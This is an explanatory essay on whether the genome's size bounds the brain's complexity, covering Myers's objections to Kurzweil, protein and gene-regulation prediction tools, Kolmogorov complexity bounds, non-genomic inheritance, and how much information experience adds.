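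RHEB is a chain of 184 amino acids. It activates MTORC1, a group of proteins that increases a cell's protein production in response to nutrients and growth signals. It inhibits MTORC2, a second group with the same central protein, MTOR. Someone with only RHEB's sequence would have no reason to look for MTOR. Researchers found the connection by changing the amount or activity of one protein and measuring what happened to others.

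FABP7, short for "fatty acid binding protein 7", has 132 amino acids. Myers quoted a 2005 study of the mouse version of its gene. The researchers found a protein binding site in the DNA beside the gene. Radial glia, the cells that produce many of the brain's neurons, could not use the gene without this site. The protein that binds there works with the loose piece of Notch. Mice lacking two of the Notch receptors also made much less of the gene's product in the forebrain. FABP7 is therefore one of the genes that Notch signalling turns on.

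RHEB supports Myers's argument better than FABP7 does. The discovery about FABP7 concerns control DNA outside the part that codes for the protein. Nobody could find that DNA in the protein's 132 amino acids, but it is part of the genome, and Kurzweil was counting the whole genome. FABP7's sequence is also fairly informative, since a biologist could guess from its resemblance to related proteins that it binds fatty acids.

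### Twelve bytes and eight bytes

Myers wrote that Kurzweil would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes and FABP7 to 8. He didn't show his working, but he seems to have divided the number of amino acids in each protein by 16, which gives 11.5 and 8.25. Sixteen is the ratio of Kurzweil's 800 million bytes to his 50 million.

If so, Myers made two mistakes. He started with one byte for each amino acid instead of the six bits that its three bases take. He also applied the average compression for the whole genome to the coding part, which barely compresses. Kurzweil's own calculation in his 2005 book had reduced that part by only about 40%.

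| | RHEB | FABP7 |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids | 184 | 132 |
| Myers's figure for Kurzweil, in bytes | 12 | 8 |
| Coding sequence at 2 bits per base, in bytes | 138 | 99 |
| At Kurzweil's 4.4 bits per amino acid, in bytes | 101 | 73 |
| After the further compression he guessed at, in bytes | 81 | 58 |

Even by Kurzweil's method, Myers's figures are too low by a factor of at least seven. Correcting them doesn't weaken Myers's point about biology, because one can learn hardly more about what RHEB does from 138 bytes than from 12.

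Myers's point about RHEB has little to do with Kurzweil's sum. With the 138 bytes, a laboratory could order the gene, put it into bacteria and collect the protein without knowing what it was for. Understanding RHEB also requires knowing about MTOR and the rest of the pathway, and that takes experiments. But MTOR has a gene too, and Kurzweil's total for the genome already includes it. Whether the two proteins affect each other depends on their shapes and chemistry, so their interaction adds nothing to the byte count, even though such interactions can take biologists years to work out.

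### The 2020 prediction

Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer a single unknown protein sequence and get back "a complete description of all of its functions". He also guaranteed that nobody would have measured every function and interaction of every protein involved in the brain. Both predictions came true, and neither goal had been reached by late 2026.

The first prediction was safe because of the words "complete" and "all". A protein may do different things in different tissues and at different ages, so even if a computer produced a description, biologists could hardly tell whether it was complete.

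Myers's argument was weaker on protein folding, which he called unsolved and "an essential first step". CASP is a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its organisers announced the results of the fourteenth round in November 2020. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and researchers informally regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Biologists therefore had a practical way to get from sequence to structure for most single proteins before the end of 2020, the year Myers had named.

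AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it compares a sequence with related ones from other species rather than working out from the laws of physics how the chain folds. In 2010 Myers had treated folding as something to solve before anyone could attempt the rest, and ten years later DeepMind solved the useful part of it by training on data. By 2026, as *Combining structural modeling and deep learning* notes, there were AlphaFold models for more than 200 million proteins. *Capturing protein-protein interactions in plants* lists two remaining gaps for the later AlphaFold 3, which has difficulty with stretches of protein that have no fixed shape and with large complexes of many proteins.

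### From structure to function

Myers also wrote that there was no way to calculate how one protein interacts with the tens of thousands of others in a cell. Humans have about 20,000 kinds of protein, which makes 200 million possible pairs. *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions* cites estimates that 70,000 to 650,000 of these pairs interact, and reports that only about 9,000 have a known joint structure.

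Zhang, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the human interactome*, screened all 200 million pairs of human proteins by computer. They predicted 18,316 interactions, 5,578 of them new, and expected nine out of ten to be correct. This is far more than Myers thought possible, but it is between 3% and 26% of the estimated total. *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* compared such screens with laboratory methods. The confident predictions were about as reliable as experimental results, but in yeast the experiments found more than 40 times as many new interactions. Once an experiment had found an interaction that the computer screens had missed, AlphaFold could often model it.

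Programs that predict protein function usually choose labels from a standard vocabulary called the Gene Ontology. Some labels describe what a protein does chemically, and others describe the larger process it takes part in, such as controlling cell division. Researchers often score the predictions with Fmax, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the program found. A perfect score is 1. In a 2025 comparison, the program GOBeacon scored 0.583 for chemical function and 0.561 for biological process. BLAST, which looks for similar proteins whose functions are already known, scored 0.424 and 0.263. Giving every protein the most common labels scored 0.261 for biological process, about the same as BLAST.

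The process labels come closest to what Myers wanted to know about RHEB. The best programs still get many of these labels wrong, though the programs are improving. De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, report on a contest that tests predictions against functions that researchers discover afterwards. They found higher accuracy than in any earlier round, and they credit predicted structures, the growing number of experimental results, and protein language models, which learn the statistics of amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn those of text.

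Even general-purpose AI models can now infer some of a protein's function from its sequence. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, gave four of them the sequences of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Three, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, classified all 20 normal kinases as active, and none as active after the researchers changed one crucial amino acid. In a control test, 58 similar changes at positions with no known role did not alter the two Claude models' classifications.

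The same models did worse on proteins with newly released structures. For 12 of these that had no close match among earlier structures, Fable 5.2 predicted the local shape of the chain with 76% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the most common shape. The models correctly named the function of at most half of the newly released proteins.

One of the kinases in this study, a worm protein called kin-32, illustrates what Myers meant. All three of the stronger models classified it as active because it has the usual working parts, but when researchers produced it in mouse cells, they could measure no activity. The models classified two plant proteins as inactive, in agreement with the proteins' names in a standard database, although a laboratory test had found that they can attach phosphate to themselves. None of these tests settles what the proteins do in a living worm or plant,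 as Mungall and Joachimiak point out, but in each case an experiment contradicted the conclusion the models had drawn from the sequence alone.

High scores may also be unreliable. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that the databases that help train language models may also supply the correct answers in the tests. The models do worse on genes without known relatives, where predictions would be most useful.

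### Predicting the conditional logic

AlphaGenome, another DeepMind program, models the part of the genome that Myers called conditional logic. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) trained it to take a million letters of DNA and predict 5,930 kinds of laboratory measurement for human cells. These include how active each gene is in a given tissue and which parts of the DNA are open to the proteins that control genes. It matched or beat the best other program in 25 of 26 tests of predicting how a change in the DNA alters such measurements.

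AlphaGenome's results are still far from a full account of gene control. Across known variants that affect a gene's activity, the correlation between its predicted effects and the measured ones was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The previous best program scored 0.39. At a setting where AlphaGenome gets the direction of the effect right 90% of the time, it predicts the direction for 41% of these variants, compared with 19% for the previous best.

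AlphaGenome has trouble predicting the effects of control DNA more than 100,000 letters from its gene, and differences between cell types. The second problem matters more for a brain, which has many cell types. Avsec and colleagues also say that complex traits depend on development and environment, which the program doesn't model. It predicts how a sequence behaves in cell types that laboratories have already measured, but not which cell types an egg with that sequence would produce or where those cells would go.

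### What is left of the objections

If Kurzweil was only estimating complexity, Myers's objections about simulating development, folding proteins and understanding RHEB do not apply. Myers also softened the RHEB objection. In the body of the post he insisted that nobody could simulate a whole brain without knowing exactly how RHEB works, but in the note he added later he said he did not expect a simulator to imitate every protein.

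Myers's remark about the environment and the history of cells is a more serious challenge to the genome bound, but the fly neuroblast shows how hard it is to tell whether development has added any information. Richa and colleagues don't know why the cell that becomes the neuroblast is smaller than the others in its cluster. They mention certain gene-controlling proteins as a possible cause, in which case the genome may already account for the difference. They also mention forces from the movement of the surrounding tissue, which may follow from earlier steps that genes control or may vary by chance from one embryo to the next. If the cell is determined by chance, which one it is may hardly matter to the animal, since any cell in the cluster could have become the neuroblast.

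To refute the genome bound, Myers needed an example of development adding important information that the embryo did not inherit. Neither RHEB nor FABP7 is such an example, and neither is anything else in his first post. He came closer four days later, when he made a comparison to the transistors in a processor and remarked that each neuron differs from its neighbours.

### Does growth have to run?

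The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger made a stronger version of Myers's case in his 2021 book *The Self-Assembling Brain*. He argues that the genome encodes growth and does not describe the result. In his view, nobody can read the structure of a finished brain directly from the DNA, because the information unfolds only as cells go through each step of growth, which takes time and energy.

He illustrates this with Rule 110, a simple system in which a row of black and white squares produces the next row. Each square's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so eight yes-or-no answers define the rule, and they fit in one byte. Yet the rule can produce intricate patterns, and the mathematician Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. There is therefore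 no general way to predict what it will do without working through the rows.

If brains are like this, Myers was right that anyone who starts from the genome has to go through development. Even a biologist who knew every letter of the DNA and all of chemistry would have to simulate the brain's growth or wait for it to happen. That would be a stronger obstacle than the one Myers stressed, ignorance about proteins, because more research would not remove it. But Rule 110 is an odd example to use against Kurzweil, since one byte and a starting row determine everything that follows.

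Nobody has shown that brain development is as unpredictable as Rule 110 can be, and parts of it can be predicted without simulating every step. A simple model of lateral inhibition predicts the scattered pattern of neural cells without following every molecule, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without following the chain as it folds. Hiesinger's argument seems more plausible for the brain's wiring, where each growing fibre meets tissue that earlier growth has already changed.

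*Constructive connectomics*, a 2022 paper on how nerve fibres find their way, offers one account of that wiring. As cells divide, related cells keep similar patterns of gene activity, so the growing brain develops gradients that reflect the cells' family tree. Fibres can follow these gradients to distant places without separate directions for each route. By the paper's estimate, a plain table of the connections in a mouse brain would take about 10 trillion bytes, more than ten thousand times the size of the mouse genome. In the paper's account, growth decompresses the inherited information into that network, but the capacity of the fertilised egg largely limits how much information there is to decompress, which is close to Kurzweil's claim.

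## Can a short genome limit the complexity of a brain?

A short genome does limit the complexity of a brain's innate design, because running a process can't create information that was missing from its starting point, its rules and its inputs. But Kurzweil's 25 million bytes cover only the starting point. The rules include the cell that reads the DNA. A computer has no such cell, so estimating a program's length from the genome also requires estimating how much code it would take to replace the cell.

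### Short programs with intricate results

In ordinary speech, a complex thing has many parts that interact in complicated ways. Mathematicians have a narrower measure called Kolmogorov complexity, or K for short. An object's K is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the object and then halts. That length depends on the programming language. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) uses LISP, an old general-purpose language, as its example, but any other general-purpose language would give nearly the same results for long enough objects.

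In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the Mandelbrot set as an example of something that looks complicated but has a very low K. To draw it, a program takes each point *c* on a plane, starts with *z* = 0, and repeatedly replaces *z* with *z*² + *c*. (Both are complex numbers, which have two coordinates each.) The program colours the point black if *z* stays close to zero and leaves it white if *z* grows without limit. The edge of the black shape has spirals and tendrils at every magnification. A picture with 10,000 dots on each side takes 12.5 million bytes to store dot by dot, but a few hundred bytes of code can draw it, so its K is a few hundred bytes at most.

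A small part of the picture can have a higher K than the whole, because a program that draws one particular spiral also has to contain the spiral's position. Two coordinates of fifteen decimal digits each take about 100 bits. Similarly, a description of how human brains form may be fairly short, but a description of one person's brain, including every synapse, could be enormously longer.

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time or memory. A program that needs a trillion years counts the same as one of the same length that finishes in a second. So even if Hiesinger is right that nobody can get from a genome to a brain without growing it, that does not affect the brain's Kolmogorov complexity.

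### The bound

Treat development as a function D that takes a genome *g* and an environment *e* and produces a brain, meaning a description of its neurons and connections at some fixed level of detail. Then

K(D(*g*, *e*)) ≤ K(*g*) + K(*e*) + K(D) + *c*

where *c* is a small constant. To see why, imagine a program with four parts:

1. the shortest program that prints the genome
2. the shortest program that prints the environment
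3. the shortest program that carries out development on any genome and environment it receives
4. a few lines that run the first two parts, pass their output to the third and print the result

This program prints the brain, and its length is the sum on the right of the formula. The shortest program that prints the brain can't be longer than this one. The argument works even if nobody writes the program or has a computer fast enough to run it.

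The same result follows from two standard inequalities, which both hold to within a constant. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* includes the first, K(*x*, *y*) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*y*), which means that the shortest description of two things together is no longer than their separate shortest descriptions combined. His non-technical guide, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the second, K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*), which means that applying a rule to something adds at most the length of the rule to its shortest description.

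K(*g*) is at most about 750 million bytes, the size of the uncompressed genome. But the bound can use any genome that produces a brain of the right design, so one can replace every letter that has no function with an A. That reduces K(*g*) to the size of the functional fraction, 75 to 115 million bytes.

K(*e*) covers everything that reaches the brain from outside, from the mother's hormones to whatever the person later sees and hears. It is probably fairly small for a newborn, but for an adult it may be far larger than the genome. K(D) covers physics, chemistry and the contents of the egg apart from its genome. The constant includes the code that joins the parts together and the age at which the program stops and prints the brain. Specifying one second of a nine-month pregnancy takes about 25 bits.

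This contradicts Myers's claim that later interactions add information to the seed. When one cell signals to its neighbour through Notch, the signal is a step in carrying out D. A program that contains the genome, the environment and the rules will reproduce that signal, and every later signal that depends on it, without further input.

Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ artificial organisms, makes them compete, and prints the one with the highest score. The winner may have organs that the programmer never imagined, but its K is still no higher than the length of the program, because the program prints the winner.

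### What chance adds

The function D always gives the same brain for the same inputs, but real embryos can develop different brains from the same inputs, because molecules jostle at random and a growing fibre may turn left or right by chance. The formula therefore needs another input, a list *r* of the outcomes of these chance events, and K(*r*) has to go on the right-hand side. Random lists are almost always incompressible, so K(*r*) is roughly the length of the list.

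A full description of a particular brain can be huge. If each of the 220 trillion synapses in Ganapati's article depended on a single coin flip, recording the flips would take 27.5 trillion bytes, about 37,000 times the size of the genome. So Myers was right if he meant a particular brain in full detail. Kurzweil agreed. In his 2001 reply to Jaron Lanier on Edge, he estimated that the data on the brain's connections alone would be a million times larger than the information in the genome. His explanation, which is consistent with Myers's view, was that the genome specifies processes that start from randomness and then organise themselves "to increase the amount of information represented".

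However, the coin flips are not part of the innate design. With different flips, the embryo would have grown a different brain that worked about as well. Identical twins are a natural version of this experiment, because their brains differ in detail but both can learn to talk. As Yudkowsky puts it, swallowing a bucket of random bits would raise anybody's K without making them better at mathematics. The embryo inherits a procedure that takes whatever flips occur and nearly always produces a working brain. A description of this procedure has to include where the flips come in and what the odds are, but it can leave out the results.

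Chance could in theory supply some of the design. If a brain needed ten wiring decisions to come out a certain way and only chance settled them, one embryo in 1,024 would get all ten right. With a hundred such decisions, fewer than one in 10³⁰ would. Most embryos that reach birth have working brains, so chance can't be supplying more than a few bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* reviews general theorems of this kind that Leonid Levin proved. Processing a string doesn't increase its information about another string by more than a constant, and similar limits hold when the processing includes random steps.

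A growing brain could turn random wiring into useful wiring by trial and error, removing some synapses and keeping others. But something has to determine which synapses stay. If a rule in the cells does this, the rule comes from the genome or the other inherited material, which the formula already counts. If the brain's activity in response to the world does it, part of the information comes from experience, which the formula also counts.

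### The processor and the game

Myers's comparison with counting an Intel processor's transistors sounds like a counterexample to this argument, because copying the processor doesn't give anyone Microsoft Word or, in another of his examples, the game Halo: Reach.

In both cases, the missing information comes from outside. Programmers wrote Word, and somebody loaded it onto the computer. In the formula, the processor is part of D and the software is an input, so the bound for a computer running Word includes the length of Word. If a computer had no disc drive, keyboard or network, everything it computed would follow from its circuits and the initial contents of its memory. That isolated computer is the proper comparison for processing alone, and a game could appear in it only if a short description of the game was there from the start.

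Myers then wrote that nobody can buy "the human OS" on a DVD and install it in an artificial brain, so researchers would have to work it out too. This is a fair point about the labour involved, but he didn't say where people get this operating system. If they inherit it, it comes from the genome or something else in the egg. If they learn it, it is part of *e*, and Kurzweil's claim didn't cover learning.

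The same reasoning applies to Myers's remark that neurons of the same type are each "as unique as a snowflake". He was right that a brain of exactly identical neurons wouldn't work. If the neurons only need to vary, a program can draw each one's shape at random from a suitable range, which takes a line or two of code. If the exact differences between neurons matter, those differences must again come from inheritance or experience. Emulating Kurzweil's own brain, another of Myers's examples, would take a great deal of information about Kurzweil, most of it from his life.

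The analogy also reverses Kurzweil's mistake. Counting transistors leaves out the software, but Kurzweil left out the machine when he measured the genome, which is closer to software.

### A computer has no cell

An interpreter, here, is anything that turns a description into the thing described. Three bits are enough to select a cappuccino on a coffee machine with eight buttons, but they don't fully describe the drink, because the recipe is in the machine. Similarly, the genome's size measures the brain's design only for someone who already has a cell to interpret the genome.

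If the shortest description of an object in one language has length K, its shortest description in another language has length at most K plus a constant. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits this theorem to Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff, who reached it independently, and notes that the constant can be seen as the length of a program that interprets the first language in the second. The constant is the same for every object, so it makes little difference in the study of longer and longer objects. But Kurzweil was interested in a single object of 50 million bytes, and the theorem would be useless to him if the interpreter were 50 billion bytes long.

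So how long is K(D), the interpreter for DNA? The answer depends on whether the program ever has to run.

If it doesn't, K(D) could be short. Cells obey the same physics as everything else, and the equations that govern atoms and molecules fit on a few pages. Yudkowsky uses 500 bits as a stand-in for the laws of the whole universe, though he didn't calculate that number. Given those equations, a genome and a description of a fertilised egg, a computer with unlimited speed and memory could simulate the egg atom by atom until it developed a brain. The programmer wouldn't have to know what RHEB does or how any protein folds, because both would follow from the equations.

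No real computer could run such a program. A cell has many trillions of atoms, and the exact equations become impractical to solve for far fewer. A practical simulation would need shortcuts, such as rules for how each kind of protein folds, what it binds to and how fast, and how the cell's skeleton responds to a pull. Some require a lot of code, and others require tables of measurements. AlphaFold, for example, uses a very large set of learned numbers and covers only one of the steps. Together, the shortcuts could easily be longer than the genome.

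This is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than the processor analogy. The trillions of lines of code he was arguing against were ones that programmers would write and computers would run. The bound limits the length of a program that may take longer than the age of the universe to finish, and by itself it doesn't limit the length of a usable program.

### What else an embryo inherits

In August 2010, readers of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, argued about whether important information might lie outside the genome. They were commenting on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a post on a different subject.

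One commenter sided with Kurzweil and wrote that the genome places a "tight upper bound" on the K of the embryonic brain. He was very confident that specifying how to generate the structure of an embryonic AI's brain would take well under 7 billion bits. That is about 875 million bytes, slightly more than the whole uncompressed genome, so his argument didn't depend on Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes. He gave two reasons for ignoring other sources of information. The genome already encodes important parts of the surroundings in which an embryo develops, such as its basic metabolism, and biologists know of very little inherited information outside the DNA sequence. He wrote that the mechanisms they understand for passing on such information take hundreds of times more genetic information to build than they can transmit.

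Tim Tyler answered with a passage from an essay in which he discussed Kurzweil's 2006 presentation of the genome argument at Stanford and noted that Douglas Hofstadter had criticised it at the same event. Tyler agreed that one can ignore what the egg's cytoplasm, the material outside its nucleus, passes on. He proposed the laws of physics as another possible source of design information. Under the anthropic principle, observers can only find themselves in a universe that allows observers to exist. Physics has several constants whose values look arbitrary, such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Tyler suggested that these values may partly encode the design of intelligent brains, and he thought nobody could yet limit how much design information they hold.

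The first commenter agreed that the digits of a physical constant could hold any amount of information, since thirty billion decimal digits hold about 100 billion bits. But he doubted that digits beyond the first hundred or so affect brains. The constants have also stayed the same since the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, while genomes have changed, and he attributed the brains of humans, dolphins, parrots and octopuses to those changes. Tyler replied that the potential for brains might have been in physics all along. He also argued that, because of chaos, tiny changes in a constant would soon alter the course of a billiard game and could in time prevent a baby's brain from developing properly. Another commenter objected that neurons don't depend on the exact positions of their atoms.

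Chaos counts against Tyler's argument. Heat jostles the molecules in every embryo far more than a change in the hundredth digit of a constant would, and it does so differently each time, yet embryos keep growing working brains. Development must therefore be insensitive to disturbances of that size, and a digit can't carry instructions if its effects are too small to distinguish from this random motion. That leaves the earlier digits, which hold little information. The standard theory of particle physics has about 26 constants, and a hundred digits of each, far more precision than any embryo could use, would come to 2,600 digits, or about 1,100 bytes.

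Physics does help the genome in a simpler way. Fat molecules in water arrange themselves into membranes, and protein chains fold, without any instructions beyond their own chemistry. A programmer would have to supply these processes, which a genome can rely on. But this is the same difference between cells and computers discussed earlier, and it doesn't require the physical constants to contain a hidden plan of the brain.

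In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, responded to the common objection that the genome is useless without the cell and the womb, so their complexity should count too. He said this doesn't undermine the argument, because the genome also designs the cell and the womb. He believed that epigenetic inheritance holds much less design information than the genome, but invited correction.

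His reply is mostly right but has a small flaw. The genome contains the genes for ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, but a cell needs ribosomes to make anything from those genes. Programmers know the same problem from compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form the computer can run. A compiler may be written in the language it translates, and then nobody can use its source code without an earlier working copy. The source code describes the compiler almost completely, but something from outside is still needed to start the process.

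The genetic code, the table that matches 64 groups of bases to amino acids, is a good test of how much information has to come from outside the genome. A cell that used a different code would make different proteins from the same DNA, so an embryo has to inherit the code in working order. Writing out the table takes 64 choices among 21 options, which is about 280 bits, or 35 bytes.

Other inherited additions to the DNA sequence hold more information. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. The best known are methyl groups, which attach mostly at sites where a C comes before a G. The human genome has about 28 million of these sites. Recording whether each site has a methyl group, in both copies of the genome, would take 7 million bytes. The real figure is much lower, because the early embryo erases most of the marks and neighbouring sites tend to match.

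The egg also contains proteins and RNA from the mother, and the location of some of them matters. In fruit flies, RNA that the mother places at one end of the egg determines where the head will form. Recording the amounts of 20,000 kinds of protein in each of a hundred regions of the egg, at ten bits each, would take 2.5 million bytes. That is only a guess at how much detail matters, but probably a generous one for a mammal, whose embryo depends less on the layout of the egg than a fly's does.

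| What an embryo inherits | Rough size in bytes |
|---|---|
| DNA whose sequence matters | 75 to 115 million |
| Methyl marks, if the embryo kept them all | 7 million |
| Amounts and positions of proteins in the egg (a guess) | 2.5 million |
| Mitochondrial genome | 4,100 |
| Genetic code | 35 |

Cloning across species gives some evidence that the egg itself contributes little. In 2020 a domestic ferret gave birth to a cloned black-footed ferret. The clone's nucleus came from black-footed ferret cells frozen in the 1980s, and the egg came from a domestic ferret, yet she grew into a black-footed ferret. The two species are closely related, so their eggs could still share a good deal of information that isn't in the nucleus, but the differences between them seem to be almost entirely in the DNA.

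The limit set by the genome therefore still holds after considering other sources of information, though inherited information outside the genome raises it by perhaps a tenth. None of this helps someone write a working simulation. Byrnes himself didn't consider the size of the genome the best argument for a simple brain.

### Equal ability without simulation

In *Complexity of Intelligence*, a blog post from 11 September 2010, three weeks after Kurzweil's reply, E. W. Jordan called the dispute a draw. Myers was probably right that a working simulation of the brain would take more than 50 million bytes, because it would have to include so much chemistry and biology. But AI researchers need only a program that can do roughly what a brain does, and Jordan thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a program would fit in 50 million bytes.

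The argument compares the collection of algorithms that DNA can produce through development with the collection that a computer can run. Some algorithms in each collection are intelligent, and the rarer they are, the more bits it takes to pick one out. If one algorithm in 2ᴺ is intelligent, picking it out takes about N bits. So comparing how many bytes intelligence takes in DNA and in code requires comparing how common intelligent algorithms are in the two collections.

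Jordan then proposed as a rule that a problem with a solution of N bytes in one collection should have a solution of about N bytes or less in the other, unless the first is specially suited to the problem or the second is specially bad at it. By this rule, if the genome specifies intelligence in 50 million bytes, a computer program could do so in about 50 million or less, unless something between the DNA and the finished brain makes intelligence much easier to specify than it would be in code. Jordan took Myers's position to imply that something like this exists, and asked what it could be.

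DNA does have special advantages for some problems. A computer needs a long program to work out how a protein folds, while a cell simply makes the protein. DNA is also very good at arranging atoms in stable structures and at building things that copy themselves, and Jordan pointed out that it wouldn't exist for long otherwise. But intelligence isn't a low-level side effect of how cells work, and cells don't need it to survive, so there is no similar reason to expect DNA to be good at it. Everything that evolution later added for building brains is in the DNA sequence, so the 50 million bytes already include it. Jordan concluded that most of the machinery between genes and thought is implementation detail that a programmer could leave out, and expected the real program to be orders of magnitude shorter.

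The rule about N bytes is a guess about two very different languages, although Jordan described the argument as a proof. The theorem on changing interpreters guarantees only that the program needs no more than 50 million bytes plus an interpreter. The same task usually takes programs of similar length in two general-purpose programming languages, because people designed both for similar tasks, but nobody designed chemistry for those tasks. A soap film on a bent wire forms a surface of least area with no program, while a computer needs code for geometry and optimisation to compute the same surface.

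Whether intelligence resembles the soap film depends on which features of cells it relies on. Several of the obvious ones take little code to simulate. Chemical signals spread by diffusion, which a program can imitate in a few lines. Billions of neurons work in parallel, which mainly saves time, and a short loop can update any number of simulated neurons. Neurons also strengthen or weaken their synapses according to recent activity, and simple versions of this process can be written as short rules.

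A program simulating the brain would need more code if a neuron's computing depended on the fine details of its proteins. Even then, it would have to describe each kind of neuron only once and could reuse the description. Surveys of human brain tissue have distinguished more than 3,000 types of cell. If a good model of each took 10,000 bytes, they would add 30 million bytes. This would push the total past Jordan's limit of 50 million, but nowhere near a trillion lines of code. The wiring is a larger uncertainty. Growing fibres find their way by responding to hundreds of molecules on other cells, and nobody knows whether a programmer could describe an equally good wiring plan in as few bytes as the genome does.

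Tyler's anthropic principle is also a bigger problem for Jordan's argument than it was for the LessWrong commenter's. People know of DNA-based intelligence because they are examples of it. If the universe contains many kinds of chemistry and only a few can easily produce brains, observers will mostly find themselves made of one of those few. So the fact that intelligence arose from DNA is some reason to think that DNA is better suited to it than chemistry in general. This weakens Jordan's presumption that there is nothing special about DNA, although it doesn't show that DNA is better suited to intelligence than a computer, which can do arithmetic and store exact copies much more easily than any cell can.

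Jordan's conclusion is plausible, but "overwhelmingly probable" is too strong. A larger limit would make the conclusion safer. Raising the limit from 50 million bytes to 115 million, the top of the range for the functional fraction, and adding another 115 million for things that cells do more easily than code does, gives 230 million. This would still be a small fraction of what Kurzweil's opponents had in mind, but it rests on the same untested assumption that nothing in a cell's chemistry is both essential to intelligence and very long to describe.

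Jordan also compared the program with the brain's abilities without mentioning that a brain acquires most of its useful abilities after birth. The genome's 50 million bytes produce a newborn, who can't read, count or recognise a chair. A program of the same length and ability would start with just as little knowledge and would have to get the rest from outside.

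## How much does the brain take from experience?

An adult brain holds far more detail than a genome could supply, and much of the useful detail comes from experience. Kurzweil didn't dispute this and limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella objected that no brain is ever in that state. He was right that parts of the brain fail to develop normally without input, but a brain can need an input without getting much information from it. The embryo also produces some of the input itself before birth.

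### What the eyes supply

Novella's examples in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* included, besides the visual cortex and the language areas, binocular vision, which depends on both eyes being able to see, and the motor system, which depends on working against gravity. He concluded that this feedback adds information to the brain, so the genome limits the brain's complexity less than Kurzweil thought.

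Novella cited no experiments, but there are famous ones on vision. In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of young kittens shut and opened it two or three months later. The eye still worked, but almost no cells in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kittens behaved as if they were blind in that eye. Closing one eye in adult cats had no such effect, so the cortex depends on input from both eyes during a limited period early in life.

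When Hubel and Wiesel closed both of a kitten's eyes, many more cells still responded to an eye that had been closed than when they closed only one. The eyes seem to compete for cells in the cortex, and a closed eye loses mainly because the other one is active. Hubel and Wiesel also recorded from kittens that had never seen anything. Some cells already responded best to lines at a particular angle, as they do in adult cats, though the responses were weak.

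The retina's own activity helps prepare the visual system before the eyes open. Long before the retina can respond normally to images, a wave of firing spreads through neighbouring nerve cells in it about once a minute and then dies out. Cells close together fire at nearly the same time, and the two eyes produce their waves independently. The pattern therefore shows which fibres come from neighbouring points and which come from the same eye. Synapses that are active together tend to strengthen, so the growing brain can use this pattern to sort its connections. In mice with a mutation that disrupts the waves, the brain's map of the visual field is blurred and the fibres from the two eyes don't separate properly.

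Novella counted the body as part of the brain's environment, and by that definition every brain interacts with its environment as it develops. But the retina grows from the same genome as the cortex, so retinal waves bring in no design information from outside. They are a step in development that the genome bound already covers. Chance affects the timing of each wave, but any normal series of waves is enough for normal development.

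Light after birth comes from outside, but a kitten raised in a barn and one raised in a flat both develop normal vision, although they have seen almost none of the same things. They must need something the two places have in common, such as edges, solid objects and a similar view from each eye. This input is like the keypress in a program that waits for someone to press any key. The program can't continue without the keypress, but the keypress adds almost no information.

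Children learn language from other people. A child who hears Finnish grows up speaking Finnish, and has to learn the sounds and meanings of tens of thousands of words. Kurzweil had excluded such learned information from his estimate.

Nobody has a good figure for how much information experience adds. By a common estimate, each human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye sends 6 billion bits in ten minutes, as many as the uncompressed genome holds. Most of this input repeats what the eye sent a moment earlier, and the brain keeps only a small part of it. If each of 100 trillion synapses can hold 3 bits, a brain can store 300 trillion bits, but it is unclear how much of that capacity it uses for anything a person has learned.

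### The brain and Windows Vista

Yudkowsky faced Novella's objection in a June 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He said that most of our 750 million bytes of DNA are almost certainly junk and that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista, a Microsoft operating system. He thought that something so small and so powerful probably involves about a thousand deep insights into intelligence, which people would have to understand before building it.

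*Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a post by a philosophy graduate who had also studied neuroscience, criticises this passage. One of its objections is that a simple genome doesn't imply a simple brain, because the outside environment may supply information too.

Some readers replied that this misses the point if the subject is AI. One described a program that reaches human-level thinking after being shown a few years of video, and argued that its programmer would have achieved what AI researchers are trying to do, and that nobody would count the video as part of the program. Another pointed out that a newborn can already learn despite having received very little from the outside world, so an intelligent system doesn't have to be more complex than a newborn's brain.

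These replies are good because Yudkowsky was discussing what people would have to work out to build an AI. The objection still applies to anyone who wants to copy a particular adult's brain. The replies also don't support Yudkowsky's figure of a thousand insights, because the number of bytes in a design doesn't determine how many ideas it contains.

Since every brain needs some input, the post also suggests calling a feature "innate" if it develops under the overwhelming majority of conditions in which animals of the species actually grow up. Normal two-eyed vision then counts as innate, although it requires two working eyes. But one reader noticed that this definition is too broad for the genome argument, because those conditions have a lot in common. For example, every child discovers that dropped objects fall. That knowledge would count as innate even if it came entirely from watching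 things drop, and the size of the genome doesn't limit what children learn this way.

### One module, a billion copies

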